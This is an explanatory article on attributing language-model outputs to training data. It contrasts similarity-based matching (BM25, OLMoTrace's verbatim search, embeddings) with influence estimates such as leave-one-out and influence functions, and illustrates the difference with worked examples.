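# Matching and Causal Influence in Attributing Model Outputs to Training Data

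## Three relations between a training example and an output

Training data attribution tries to link a trained model's output to the training examples that the output depends on or came from. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses that include selecting training data, tracing factual statements, defending models against attacks, and a possible market that pays data owners. The methods fall into two broad families. After a model produces an output, post hoc matching searches the training data for examples that resemble it. Influence methods estimate how the model's behaviour would have changed if the training data had been different. Both usually produce a ranked list of documents, so the two kinds of list are easy to confuse.

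### How examples become parameters

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training sets the parameters. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually follow in an example, which is a stretch of text. The loss scores this comparison, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.40 gives a loss of about 0.92, and a probability of 0.80 gives about 0.22, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

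The program then works out, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient. A training step moves all the parameters a little way against it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $z$ for the example, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. In practice, each step averages over a batch of examples.

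Every prediction uses the same parameters, so a training step on one text also changes the model's probabilities on other texts, including texts about unrelated subjects. The finished model contains only the accumulated result of all the steps, with no record of which example changed which parameter. Finding out where an output came from therefore requires searching the training data or estimating which examples influenced it.

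Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous, general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen collection. This adapts the pretrained model to a particular domain or dataset (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pretraining data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model whose makers publish all of its training data, contain about 4.6 trillion tokens. The data for post-training, the last stage, which includes fine-tuning, contain 1.6 billion, or nearly 3,000 times fewer.

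The stages matter because a document can state a fact that the model learned at an earlier stage. In *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a multilingual model, mT5, on sentences from encyclopedia abstracts, but its pretraining data had already included all of Wikipedia. They therefore had to separate the facts that the model learned in pretraining from those it learned in fine-tuning.

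### One question and three documents

Suppose someone wants to know where the composer Ilse Varga grew up. (Varga and everything else in this example are invented.) The prompt is "The composer Ilse Varga grew up in the city of", and the model completes it with "Vienna", to which it gives a probability of 0.40. The training data contain, among much else, three documents:

- The lookalike: "The composer Ilse Brandt grew up in the city of Graz."
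- The obituary: "Varga spent her whole childhood in Vienna."
- The calendar: "Tonight in Vienna: Haydn. Tomorrow in Vienna: Schubert. Saturday in Vienna: Mahler", and so on for three hundred lines.

A document *resembles* an output to the extent that the two are similar by some measure. The simplest measure counts shared words. The prompt and its completion together contain ten different words, and the lookalike has all of them except "Varga" and "Vienna", the two that convey the fact. The obituary has three and the calendar two. Search formulas that give rare words more weight would narrow the gap between the lookalike and the other two documents.

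A document *supports* an output if it states the output's content or if that content follows from what it states. Only the obituary supports the output. The lookalike is about a different person, and the calendar never mentions Varga.

A document *influenced* an output if the output would have been less likely without it. The direct test is to retrain the model on everything except that document and measure the probability of "Vienna". Suppose the probability falls to 0.31 without the calendar and 0.36 without the obituary, and rises to 0.41 without the lookalike.

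| Document | Query words it shares | Does it state the fact? | Probability of "Vienna" without it | Change due to the document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookalike | 8 of 10 | No | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Obituary | 3 of 10 | Yes | 0.36 | +0.04 |
| Calendar | 2 of 10 | No | 0.31 | +0.09 |

Ranking by shared words puts the lookalike first and the calendar last, and ranking by influence reverses that order. Only the obituary supports the output, so support gives no basis for ranking the other two. The lookalike has a negative score because it taught the model to continue a very similar sentence with "Graz", which worked against the output. Deng and colleagues describe the usual convention for influence scores, in which a positive score means that an example reinforces the behaviour, a negative score means that it opposes the behaviour, and the size gives the strength of the effect.

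The calendar can affect the output because the parameters are shared. Three hundred lines that put "Vienna" next to composers' names raise the probability of "Vienna" wherever a composer and a city are mentioned together, including in Varga's sentence, so the model may be guessing there.

Documents of this kind turn up in real training data. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) gave an eight-billion-parameter model a prompt about the language of the word "Présent", and it wrongly answered "English". Among the passages that their influence method ranked highest was a web page that repeatedly stated that an entry "is only available in English". A page like that could make "English" a likelier answer to any question about languages. They also allow that repetition may simply inflate a passage's score. Their ranking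 is an estimate from gradients, and nobody checked it by retraining the model without the page.

The probabilities in the table are stipulated, and the texts of the three documents do not determine them. If ten thousand other pages also reported Varga's Viennese childhood, the obituary would support the answer as fully as before, but removing it would change almost nothing. If the obituary were the only page to mention Varga, it might well have the largest influence of the three. Support depends on the document and the statement, while influence also depends on the model, how it was trained and the rest of the data.

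### Backing a statement and causing it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that two research communities had been using the word "attribution" for different things. One looks for sources that support a statement, as a citation does. The paper calls this corroborative attribution. These sources can come from inside or outside the training data, and they would serve equally well if a different model had produced the same words. The other community looks for the training sources that led the model to make the statement, which the paper calls contributive attribution. The test for a contributing source compares the model with one trained without that source.

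Their running example is the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" with the answer "3,475 kilometers". An astronomy page written after the model's training ended can corroborate that answer but cannot have helped cause it.

Their corroborative class covers three tests: an exact match of words, a valid paraphrase, and entailment. Exact match fits poorly with the other two because a document can contain the same words as a claim without supporting it. If an output gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers, a page about a river of that length contains the answer word for word but is not evidence for it. A page that quotes a claim in order to deny it also passes the test. This is a good reason to treat resemblance as a separate relation, even though a document that closely matches a statement will often support it too.

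Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, divide the relations differently and group corroborative attribution with similarity. They state that similarity does not show that the model relied on a text, and that a text that did have a causal effect may seem unrelated to the output. The lookalike is an example of the first case, and the calendar is an example of the second.

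The word "attribution" is used inconsistently. Deng and colleagues define data attribution as measuring influence, while Chang and colleagues reserve "attribution" for finding passages that entail a fact and distinguish it from influence. The plainer words "support" and "influence" avoid this ambiguity.

Some developers of tracing tools state which relation their results establish. OLMoTrace shows users where a model's response matches its training data verbatim. Liu and colleagues warn that the documents it retrieves are not evidence of a causal effect on the output, nor supporting evidence or citations for it, so the matches establish only resemblance. *DataDignity* (2026), a project on finding source documents for model responses, treats a high-ranked document as evidence of support but makes no definitive claim about what caused the response.

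The three relations can also hold at once. When a model recites a memorised passage, the training passage resembles the output, states its content and probably made the output more likely. Worledge and colleagues suggest an exact match together with high influence as a possible criterion for memorisation.

### Queries, proponents and embeddings

The *query* is the prompt and the output whose origin someone wants to trace. In the example, it is the whole sentence about Varga, including "Vienna". A *proponent* is a training example that a method ranks as favouring the output.

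Akyürek and colleagues use "proponent" more strictly in studying *fact tracing*, the task of finding the training documents behind a factual statement that a model makes. They define the true proponents of a query as the training examples that express the same fact. They mix these with *distractors*, examples that may look like the query without teaching its answer, and measure how well a method picks out the proponents. By that standard, the obituary is the only correct result. A method that ranked the calendar first would score lower, even if retraining would have shown that the calendar had more influence. Akyürek and colleagues concede that their scoring gives no credit for indirect proponents, which might teach a fact through a correlation or a chain of inference. But when they read through the errors, they found that most were not indirect proponents either. Some, for instance, had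 the right relation but the wrong people or places.

Matching need not rely on shared words. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, a vector, that a model computes to represent a text, and texts that the model processes in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. Akyürek and colleagues obtain one by taking the values inside the language model at a chosen layer and averaging them over all positions in the text. To compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ they use *cosine similarity*:

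$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings often have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the query is (3, 4), the lookalike (4, 3), the obituary (0, 5) and the calendar (5, 0). All four vectors have length 5. The dot products with the query are 24, 20 and 15, and dividing each by 25, the product of the two lengths, gives cosine similarities of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. Doubling the calendar's vector to (10, 0) raises its dot product to 30, higher than the lookalike's, although its direction is unchanged. Its cosine similarity stays at 0.60, which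 is why people divide by the lengths.

A different embedding model might well place the obituary closer to the query than the lookalike, since embeddings can capture meaning as well as wording. The obituary would then be a better match, but this wouldn't show how removing it from the training data would affect the output "Vienna". Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, explain that gradient-based methods approximate the effect of including a training example, while representation-based methods assume that an example is influential if it lies close to the query. They found low agreement between such families of methods in how they score the training data.

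### Another meaning of "causal tracing"

The phrase "causal tracing" is also the name of a technique for studying a model's internal workings. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to ask where in a model a fact becomes available during a single prediction. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

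1. In the clean run they record the model's activations, the intermediate values that it computes on the way to a prediction.
2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run they keep the noise but put one activation back to its clean value, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

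Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL assigned to the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

The technique is also called activation patching (*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, 2026). *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect it assigns to one component also includes interactions with other components. Because the experiment holds the parameters and the training data fixed, it can locate the activations that carry "Seattle" but cannot identify the documents from which the model learned where the Space Needle is.

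Applied to training data, causal tracing will from here on mean following an effect on the model's behaviour back to the examples that produced it. Researchers can combine the two kinds of tracing. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) starts from an internal unit with an identifiable function, such as an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text), and estimates which training samples shaped it. It then checks those estimates by removing or adding samples during pretraining.

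## How matching methods find similar training examples

Matching methods search the training data for texts similar to the query. BM25 compares words, OLMoTrace looks for identical runs of text, and other methods compare vectors that a model computes.

### Word overlap with BM25

BM25 is a formula that search engines have used for decades. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query, and a rare word counts for more than a common one. The formula has many variants, and Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, gives this widely used one:

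$$\text{BM25}(Q, D) = \sum_{q \in Q} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N - n(q) + 0.5}{n(q) + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f(q, D)}{f(q, D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words of the query $Q$. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $n(q)$ is how many contain the word $q$. The word occurs $f(q, D)$ times in document $D$, which is $|D|$ words long, and $L_{\text{avg}}$ is the average document length. The setting $k_1$, commonly 1.2, controls how much repetition matters, and $b$, commonly 0.75, controls how much length matters.

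The logarithm is the word's weight. The fraction is 0 if the document lacks the word. It rises towards 1 with each repetition of the word, but more slowly in long documents.

Suppose the query is "The composer Ilse Varga grew up in the city of Vienna" and the two documents are the lookalike (11 words) and the obituary (7 words), in a collection of a million short documents that average nine words. For the lookalike, the term with $k_1$ is 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 11/9) = 1.4, so a word that appears once gets 1/2.4, or about 0.42, of its weight. For the obituary, the term is 1.0, so a word that appears once gets half its weight.

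| Query word | Documents containing it | Weight | Lookalike | Obituary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the, of, in | 600,000; 500,000; 400,000 | 0.51; 0.69; 0.92 | 1.27 | 0.46 |
| up | 50,000 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 0 |
| city | 10,000 | 4.61 | 1.92 | 0 |
| grew | 4,000 | 5.52 | 2.30 | 0 |
| composer | 2,000 | 6.21 | 2.59 | 0 |
| Vienna | 1,000 | 6.91 | 0 | 3.45 |
| Ilse | 200 | 8.51 | 3.55 | 0 |
| Varga | 20 | 10.80 | 0 | 5.40 |
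| Total | | | 12.88 | 9.31 |

("The" counts twice because the query contains it twice.) The lookalike still comes first, but its lead is much smaller than it was by raw count, which was eight shared words to three. The order also depends on how the model phrased its answer. For the query "Varga grew up in Vienna", which states the same fact, the obituary still scores 9.31, while the lookalike falls to 3.93.

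However many times the calendar repeats "Vienna", the fraction stays below 1, so the calendar's score on the original query stays below 7.9 and it still comes last.

Small differences between variants rarely matter. When Lù compared five variants at the same settings on standard search benchmarks, their average scores were between 39.5 and 39.9 out of 100. One such difference is the 1 inside the logarithm. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) explains that it keeps every weight from going negative. Without it, "the" would have a weight of −0.41 here, and a document would lose points for containing it.

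A high BM25 score means that a document shares distinctive words with the query. BM25 ignores word order, so a page that denies the query's statement can score as high as one that makes it. It also doesn't use the model, as Akyürek and colleagues point out. The ranking would be the same if a different model or a person had written the query.

Shared words can also come from formatting. Schoenegger and Roth examined which fine-tuning examples different methods identify as similar. Their BM25-based method counts two examples as similar if they have similar BM25 scores against the rest of the data. Its matches often seemed to result from repeated instructions and prompt templates. On such data, a high score may mean only that two examples begin with the same boilerplate.

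### Verbatim matching with OLMoTrace

Suppose OLMoTrace is tracing a long response in which one sentence reads "Varga grew up in the city of Vienna". The training data contain the lookalike and also a guidebook with the words "the city of Vienna", but the whole phrase "grew up in the city of Vienna" occurs nowhere. Liu and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Find the maximal matching spans. A span is an unbroken run of tokens. The program looks for spans that occur verbatim in the training data and do not lie inside a longer span that qualifies. A span may not begin or end in the middle of a word, or continue past a full stop or a line break. In the example, this yields "grew up in the city of" and "the city of Vienna", along with scraps such as "Varga".
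2. Keep the most distinctive spans. The program multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data, which gives the *span unigram probability*. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 10⁻¹⁰, while three tokens that each make up one part in 100,000 give 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter span counts as more distinctive. The number of spans kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, rounded up. For a 458-token response that is 23.
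3. Retrieve the documents. For each remaining span, the program fetches up to ten snippets that contain it, and picks ten at random if there are more.
4. Merge. Overlapping spans become one highlighted passage, and snippets from the same document become one entry.
5. Rerank. BM25 scores the retrieved documents, with the user's prompt and the response together as the query. The documents then appear in order of score, with colours for high, medium and low relevance.

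An earlier version kept the longest spans in step 2. Selecting them by unigram probability instead raised the share of relevant documents among those listed first from 57.1% to 64.3%.

The two spans in the example overlap at "the city of", so step 4 merges them, and the user sees "grew up in the city of Vienna" highlighted as a single passage, although no training document contains it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes this effect of merging in a similar tool.

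The obituary would probably not appear at all, because it shares only isolated words with the response and step 2 would filter those out. BM25 can't retrieve it either, because step 5 only reorders what the verbatim search has already found.

### Searching trillions of tokens in seconds

A 458-token response contains about 105,000 spans, and scanning 4.6 trillion tokens for each one would take far too long. OLMoTrace instead uses infini-gram, a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built around a *suffix array*. A suffix is everything from some position to the end of a text. The array lists the starting positions of all suffixes, sorted alphabetically by suffix.

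Their toy example is the string "aabaca". Numbering its letters from 0, the sorted suffixes are:

| Suffix | Starting position |
| --- | --- |
| a | 5 |
| aabaca | 0 |
| abaca | 1 |
| aca | 3 |
| baca | 2 |
| ca | 4 |

Every occurrence of a search term is the beginning of some suffix, and suffixes with the same beginning are next to each other in the list. The four suffixes that begin with "a" therefore form one block, and the program finds every occurrence of "a" by locating the block's first and last entries. It uses binary search, which checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the entry, and repeats. This takes about 40 steps for trillions of tokens, and doubling the data adds one more step.

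OLMoTrace also finds the longest match that starts at each position in the response. Liu and colleagues do this with one search per position, for the entire remainder of the response, instead of trying one token, then two, then three. The search usually fails, but it ends at the place in the list where the remainder would have stood, and one of the two neighbours there must share the longest possible beginning with it. For example, a search of the toy string for "abb" ends between "abaca" and "aca". The first shares two letters with "abb" and the second shares one, so the longest match is "ab". A response of 458 tokens needs 458 searches, which can run in parallel. A final pass discards any span that lies inside another.

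An infini-gram index takes seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for this training set, and OLMoTrace keeps it on solid-state disks. Disk speed limits how fast it can search. Each of the 40 search steps needs two disk reads, one in the sorted list and one in the text. The index is in 12 parts that must each be searched, so each token of the response requires 960 reads. At 80,000 reads a second, a 100-token response takes 1.2 seconds. Over 98 real conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, OLMoTrace's first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

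### What a verbatim match establishes

To see whether the retrieved documents were relevant, an expert rated the top five for each of the 98 conversations on a scale from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). For an early version of the system, the first-listed documents averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, as a second judge. It gave the same documents averages of 1.73 and 1.28, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. Only GPT-4o rated the final version, giving averages of 1.82 for the first-listed documents and 1.50 for the top five. These last averages may be slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues had used GPT-4o's ratings to help choose the system's settings.

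The rubric rates topic, so even a perfect 3 would not show whether the document affected the response. A match does show that the model's developers trained it on those words. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, an OLMo model solved a competition mathematics problem, and its calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared verbatim in the post-training data. The model may have memorised that line, or it may equally have learned the method from thousands of other calculations and produced the same line by itself, because there are few ways to write it.

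The absence of a match is weak evidence too, since a small change of wording breaks a span in two. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this problem in code, where someone can rename every variable without changing what the program does. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. Longer snippets broke into short pieces that many files share, and the true source no longer ranked first. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how near the top the true source ranks.

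### Comparing a model's representations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. A 12-token sentence in a 32-layer model has 384 hidden states. Comparing whole texts requires one vector per text, so researchers have to choose a layer and a way to combine, or *pool*, its token vectors.

The final layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next token, so the model predicts similar continuations at positions with similar final-layer vectors. Akyürek and colleagues used intermediate layers instead, and also tried joining the vectors of several layers into one longer vector.

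There are two common ways to pool. *Last-token pooling* keeps only the vector at the end of the text, which is the only position that can draw on the whole text in a model that processes text from left to right. *Mean pooling* averages the vectors at all positions, so it keeps more of the content from earlier in the text.

The choice of pooling method can reverse a ranking. Suppose a three-token query has the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Document A has (1, 0) at every position, and document B has (0, 1) at every position. With mean pooling, the query's cosine similarity is 0.89 to A and 0.45 to B. With last-token pooling, it is 0 to A and 1 to B.

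The choice of tokens to pool also matters. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) pools over the tokens the model generated and normally leaves out the prompt. Including the prompt would make two outputs look more alike whenever their prompts share a template.

A method can avoid these choices by using a separate *text embedding model*, trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The developer can embed the training data once and reuse the result for any traced model. But the match describes only the texts, so, as with BM25, it would be the same whichever model had produced the output. By contrast, a match in the traced model's own hidden states shows that the model represents the two texts similarly at the chosen layer.

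These two approaches can disagree a good deal. Schoenegger and Roth tested how well one method's scores predict which of two training documents another method will rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. When the two methods came from different families, accuracy exceeded 65% only for pairings of word overlap with general text embeddings. By this test, general embeddings are closer to word overlap than to the traced model's own representations.

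When they inspected individual neighbours using last-token vectors from the final layer, they often found examples of refusing unsafe requests beside examples about a model's knowledge cutoff date. The topics are unrelated, but both kinds of example teach a model how to respond in special situations, which suggests that hidden states can capture this similarity. One of the general embedding models produced similar groupings, so the effect isn't unique to hidden states.

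### Models built to report similar training data

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. It is one of two language models from 2026 designed to link their output to similar training data. For each chunk of output, the system averages the hidden states over all tokens and retrieves the training chunks whose vectors are nearest to that average. The index covers about 11 billion chunks. To make it manageable, each stored vector is compressed from 4,096 bytes to 64, and the system searches only the clusters closest to the query.

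Madsen and colleagues say they aim to retrieve texts that are similar under Steerling's own encoder, but the vectors in the index come from a different model, a text embedder with 600 million parameters. A small network converts Steerling's hidden states into the embedder's format. It is trained to predict the vector that the embedder would give the same chunk of text. If the conversion worked perfectly, the results would be the same as embedding the output text directly, without using Steerling's hidden states. A match in this system is therefore better evidence that two texts are similar in meaning than that Steerling represents them similarly.

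The reported accuracy doesn't test the conversion either, because the queries were chunks from the index. The search returned the right chunk among its top ten in 96.8% of 1,000 trials, which shows that the compression and search shortcuts reduce accuracy only slightly.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, make the link part of the prediction itself. Their model, PRISM, learns a bank of vectors called prototypes. At each position it compares the final hidden state with all of them by cosine similarity and keeps the few that are closest, 32 out of 16,384 in the largest version. The scores for the next token are then a sum:

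$$\text{scores} = W r + \sum_{i} a_i \, W p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is its similarity to the hidden state (0 if the prototype is not kept), $r$ is the part of the hidden state that the prototypes do not explain, and $W$ is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Extra terms in the training loss pull each prototype towards real token vectors and each token vector towards a prototype, so every prototype ends up among training contexts. One prototype responds to phrases such as "which cultivates in each student a sense of" and raises the scores of "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership".

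The prototypes affect the text PRISM generates. Ley and colleagues selected 86 prototypes that favour sexual vocabulary and subtracted their contributions during generation. The average rating for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the quality of the text hardly changed.

For each prototype, PRISM displays the training passages that activate it most strongly in the finished model. These passages are selected by similarity, and others may have influenced the prototype more during training. PRISM thus combines a causal link from prototype to output with a matching link from prototype to training text. Ley and colleagues also compute gradient-based influence scores from the prototypes. The displayed passages belong to single tokens, and Ley and colleagues leave tracing whole documents to future work.

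### Why the builders use matches anyway

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace retrieves "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect". Madsen and colleagues likewise write of Steerling's matches, "We do not claim training influence". Elsewhere, however, they introduce the same feature as finding the training examples that are "most influential" before explaining that it retrieves similar ones.

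Both groups chose matching because of scale. Influence functions estimate influence from gradients, and Liu and colleagues consider them intractable for trillions of training tokens. Madsen and colleagues make a similar point about their own model and call retrieval "a scalable proxy for influence". A matching system can search the full training set while a user waits, so it doesn't have to start from a small sample that may leave out the relevant document.

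The choice also rests on Liu and colleagues' rule of thumb that training texts which share wording with an output probably influenced it. Their evaluation measured speed and relevance, so it did not test this assumption. The assumption is plausible because training on one sentence changes the parameters that the model uses for similar sentences. But similarity doesn't show whether training on a text made the output more or less likely. Training on the lookalike, which shares almost every word with the query, made "Vienna" less likely.

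## What question an influence score answers

Removing the calendar from the training data lowered the probability of "Vienna" from 0.40 to 0.31. That result depends on three choices: to measure a probability, to delete the document, and to retrain the model from scratch. A different choice at any point gives a different number, and can give a different ranking of documents. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, build these choices into the definition of influence:

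$$I(q, k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q; \theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(q; \theta_D)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the query, $k$ is the number of a training example, and $\theta_D$ stands for the parameters of the actual model, trained on the dataset $D$. The counterfactual model, $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$, is the one that would have resulted from some change involving example $k$. In words, the influence of an example is the behaviour of the counterfactual model minus the behaviour of the actual one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, which matters when training involves chance. The definition has three parts:

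- The behaviour, $B$, is the number that someone measures in both models, such as a probability or a loss.
- The intervention is the change to the data, such as deleting an example or giving it more weight. Deng and colleagues list studies that intervene on single tokens, on groups of examples or on entire domains.
- The training process turns that change into a new model, for instance by retraining from scratch or by taking one more training step.

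For the calendar, the formula gives 0.31 − 0.40 = −0.09. The result is negative because the deletion reduced the behaviour. Researchers usually flip the sign for deletions, so the calendar's score is +0.09.

An influence score depends on which behaviour is measured, even for a single word. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose that only two words are possible, with logits of 3 for "Vienna" and 2 for "Graz". The probability of "Vienna" is then 0.73. If a gazetteer of Austrian cities had been left out of the training data, both logits would have been 1 lower, and the probability would still be 0.73. If a biography had been left out instead, only the logit of "Graz" would have changed, from 2 to 3, and the probability of "Vienna" would be 0.50. The gazetteer therefore has an influence of 1 on the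 logit of "Vienna" and none on its probability, while the biography has no influence on the logit and an influence of 0.23 on the probability.

### Deleting, reweighting and taking one more step

The *leave-one-out effect* is the change in behaviour after deleting one example and retraining. *Upweighting* instead gives the example extra weight in the quantity that training minimises:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon \, L(z_k, \theta)$$

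Each of the $N$ examples starts with a weight of $1/N$, so setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/N$ deletes example $k$. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes deletion as a finite step along a path of gradual reweighting. An influence function uses the slope of that path at $\epsilon = 0$, which corresponds to the actual model.

A model with one parameter shows the difference. Suppose training sets the parameter to the average of the data, 2, 2, 2 and 6. The parameter is 3, and deleting the 6 changes it to 2. The slope of the path is 3, so a step of −1/4 predicts a change of −0.75, to 2.25. The slope is therefore off by 0.25 for deletion, though it is exactly right for a very small change in weight.

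The training process can matter more than the size of the change. A *one-step* measure applies a single training step on the example to the finished model. *Re-optimisation* changes the example's weight and trains until the model settles again, so the other examples also affect the result. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the behaviour is their sum. One step on document A raises the first parameter by 10 units, and one step on document B raises the second by 1, so A has ten times B's one-step influence. But suppose the loss on the rest of the data has 100 times as much curvature in the first parameter as in the second. After re-optimisation, A's effect is only a tenth of B's.

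Li and colleagues classify the common methods in this way:

| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour on the query | Delete the example | Retrain |
| Influence function | Query loss | Increase its weight very slightly | Re-optimise near the finished model |
| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Increase its weight | Take one step |
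| Trajectory methods | Query loss | Increase its weight | Add up effects over the course of training |

Sometimes the process must also include data collection. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers systems whose behaviour affects the data they receive next. In such a system, changing one observation also changes the later data, so retraining on a fixed record would miss that part of the effect.

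### Exact answers that disagree

Li and colleagues tested how much these choices matter using logistic regression, a simple classifier for which they could compute each kind of influence almost exactly. They trained it on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. With a penalty on large parameters, this model has a single best solution, and they trained until the gradient was practically zero. Each run used 20,000 training pictures, and they ranked 1,000 of these by influence on each of 1,000 queries. They then changed one part of the definition of influence at a time.

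They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. τ can be converted into the share of pairs of examples that are in the same order in both rankings. Two of their behaviours are margins. A hard margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest other logit, and a soft margin compares the correct answer with all the others together.

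| Part changed | Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 87% |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 70% |
| Intervention | Deletion and upweighting by 0.00001 | 0.980 | 99% |
| Intervention | Deletion and upweighting by 0.1 | 0.771 | 89% |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 98% |
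| Training process | One step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 52% |

Re-optimisation and the one-step measure agree on the order of a pair of examples about as often as expected by chance. They agree more on which examples score highest. Of the examples in the top 5% by one measure, 38% were also in the top 5% by the other, compared with 5% expected by chance. This comparison is less exact than the others because Li and colleagues computed re-optimisation from the slope, with a small constant added for stability.

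Measuring a different behaviour can leave the ranking of training examples unchanged. For example, the soft margin always rises when the loss falls, and Li and colleagues prove that two behaviours that always move together give the same ranking for a single query. Their proof assumes one counterfactual model per example, and averaging over several training runs can make the rankings differ.

They repeated the experiment with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Changing the behaviour or the training process had effects similar to those in the first experiment. But deletion and upweighting gave unrelated rankings, and their scores had the same sign for only 5% to 11% of examples, while chance would give about half. A difference between the two interventions can't alone explain so much disagreement. Perhaps the network had not fully converged and kept improving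 in every run, whichever example they changed. Because the sign is flipped for deletions, a shared improvement would make upweighting scores positive and deletion scores negative.

The FashionMNIST result is cleaner, and it means that two methods can disagree without either being inaccurate. Detecting an error requires comparing a method with a reference that has the same three parts. Li and colleagues did this for one-step influence by comparing the effect the gradient predicts with the effect of actually taking the step. The rankings agreed less as the step grew for loss and hard margin, but agreement stayed high for the logit, which changes in exact proportion to this model's parameters. If two methods share all three parts and still disagree, at least one is inaccurate, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

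*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that in neural networks, influence functions often match leave-one-out retraining poorly but match another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, much better. An influence score can therefore estimate that quantity accurately and still be a poor prediction of what would happen if a training example were deleted and the model retrained.

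Someone could also use this reasoning to defend almost any score by looking for an artificial question that the score answers exactly. Li and colleagues find such a question for similarity.

### Similarity as the effect of an artificial update

A frozen model turns each text $x$ into an embedding $\phi(x)$. Only the *readout*, a list of weights $w$, can change. Its output for a text $x$ is the dot product $w \cdot \phi(x)$, and the behaviour is its output for the query $q$, $w \cdot \phi(q)$.

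Next they invent a loss for training example $k$, namely $-w \cdot \phi(x_k)$. The loss falls as the output for that example rises, and the example's label plays no part in it. The gradient is $-\phi(x_k)$, so one training step with step size $\eta$ gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta \, \phi(x_k)$$

and the output for the query changes by

$$w_{\text{new}} \cdot \phi(q) - w \cdot \phi(q) = \eta \, \phi(x_k) \cdot \phi(q)$$

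This is the dot product of the two embeddings, multiplied by a constant that is the same for every example. Ranking examples by dot product therefore gives the same order as ranking them by influence under this update. If every step had the same length, the ranking would match cosine similarity instead.

Suppose the query embedding is (3, 4) and the lookalike's is (4, 3), so their dot product is 24. With weights of (1, 1), the output for the query is 7. A training step of size 0.01 on the lookalike changes the weights to (1.04, 1.03) and the output to 7.24. The increase of 0.24 is the step size times the dot product.

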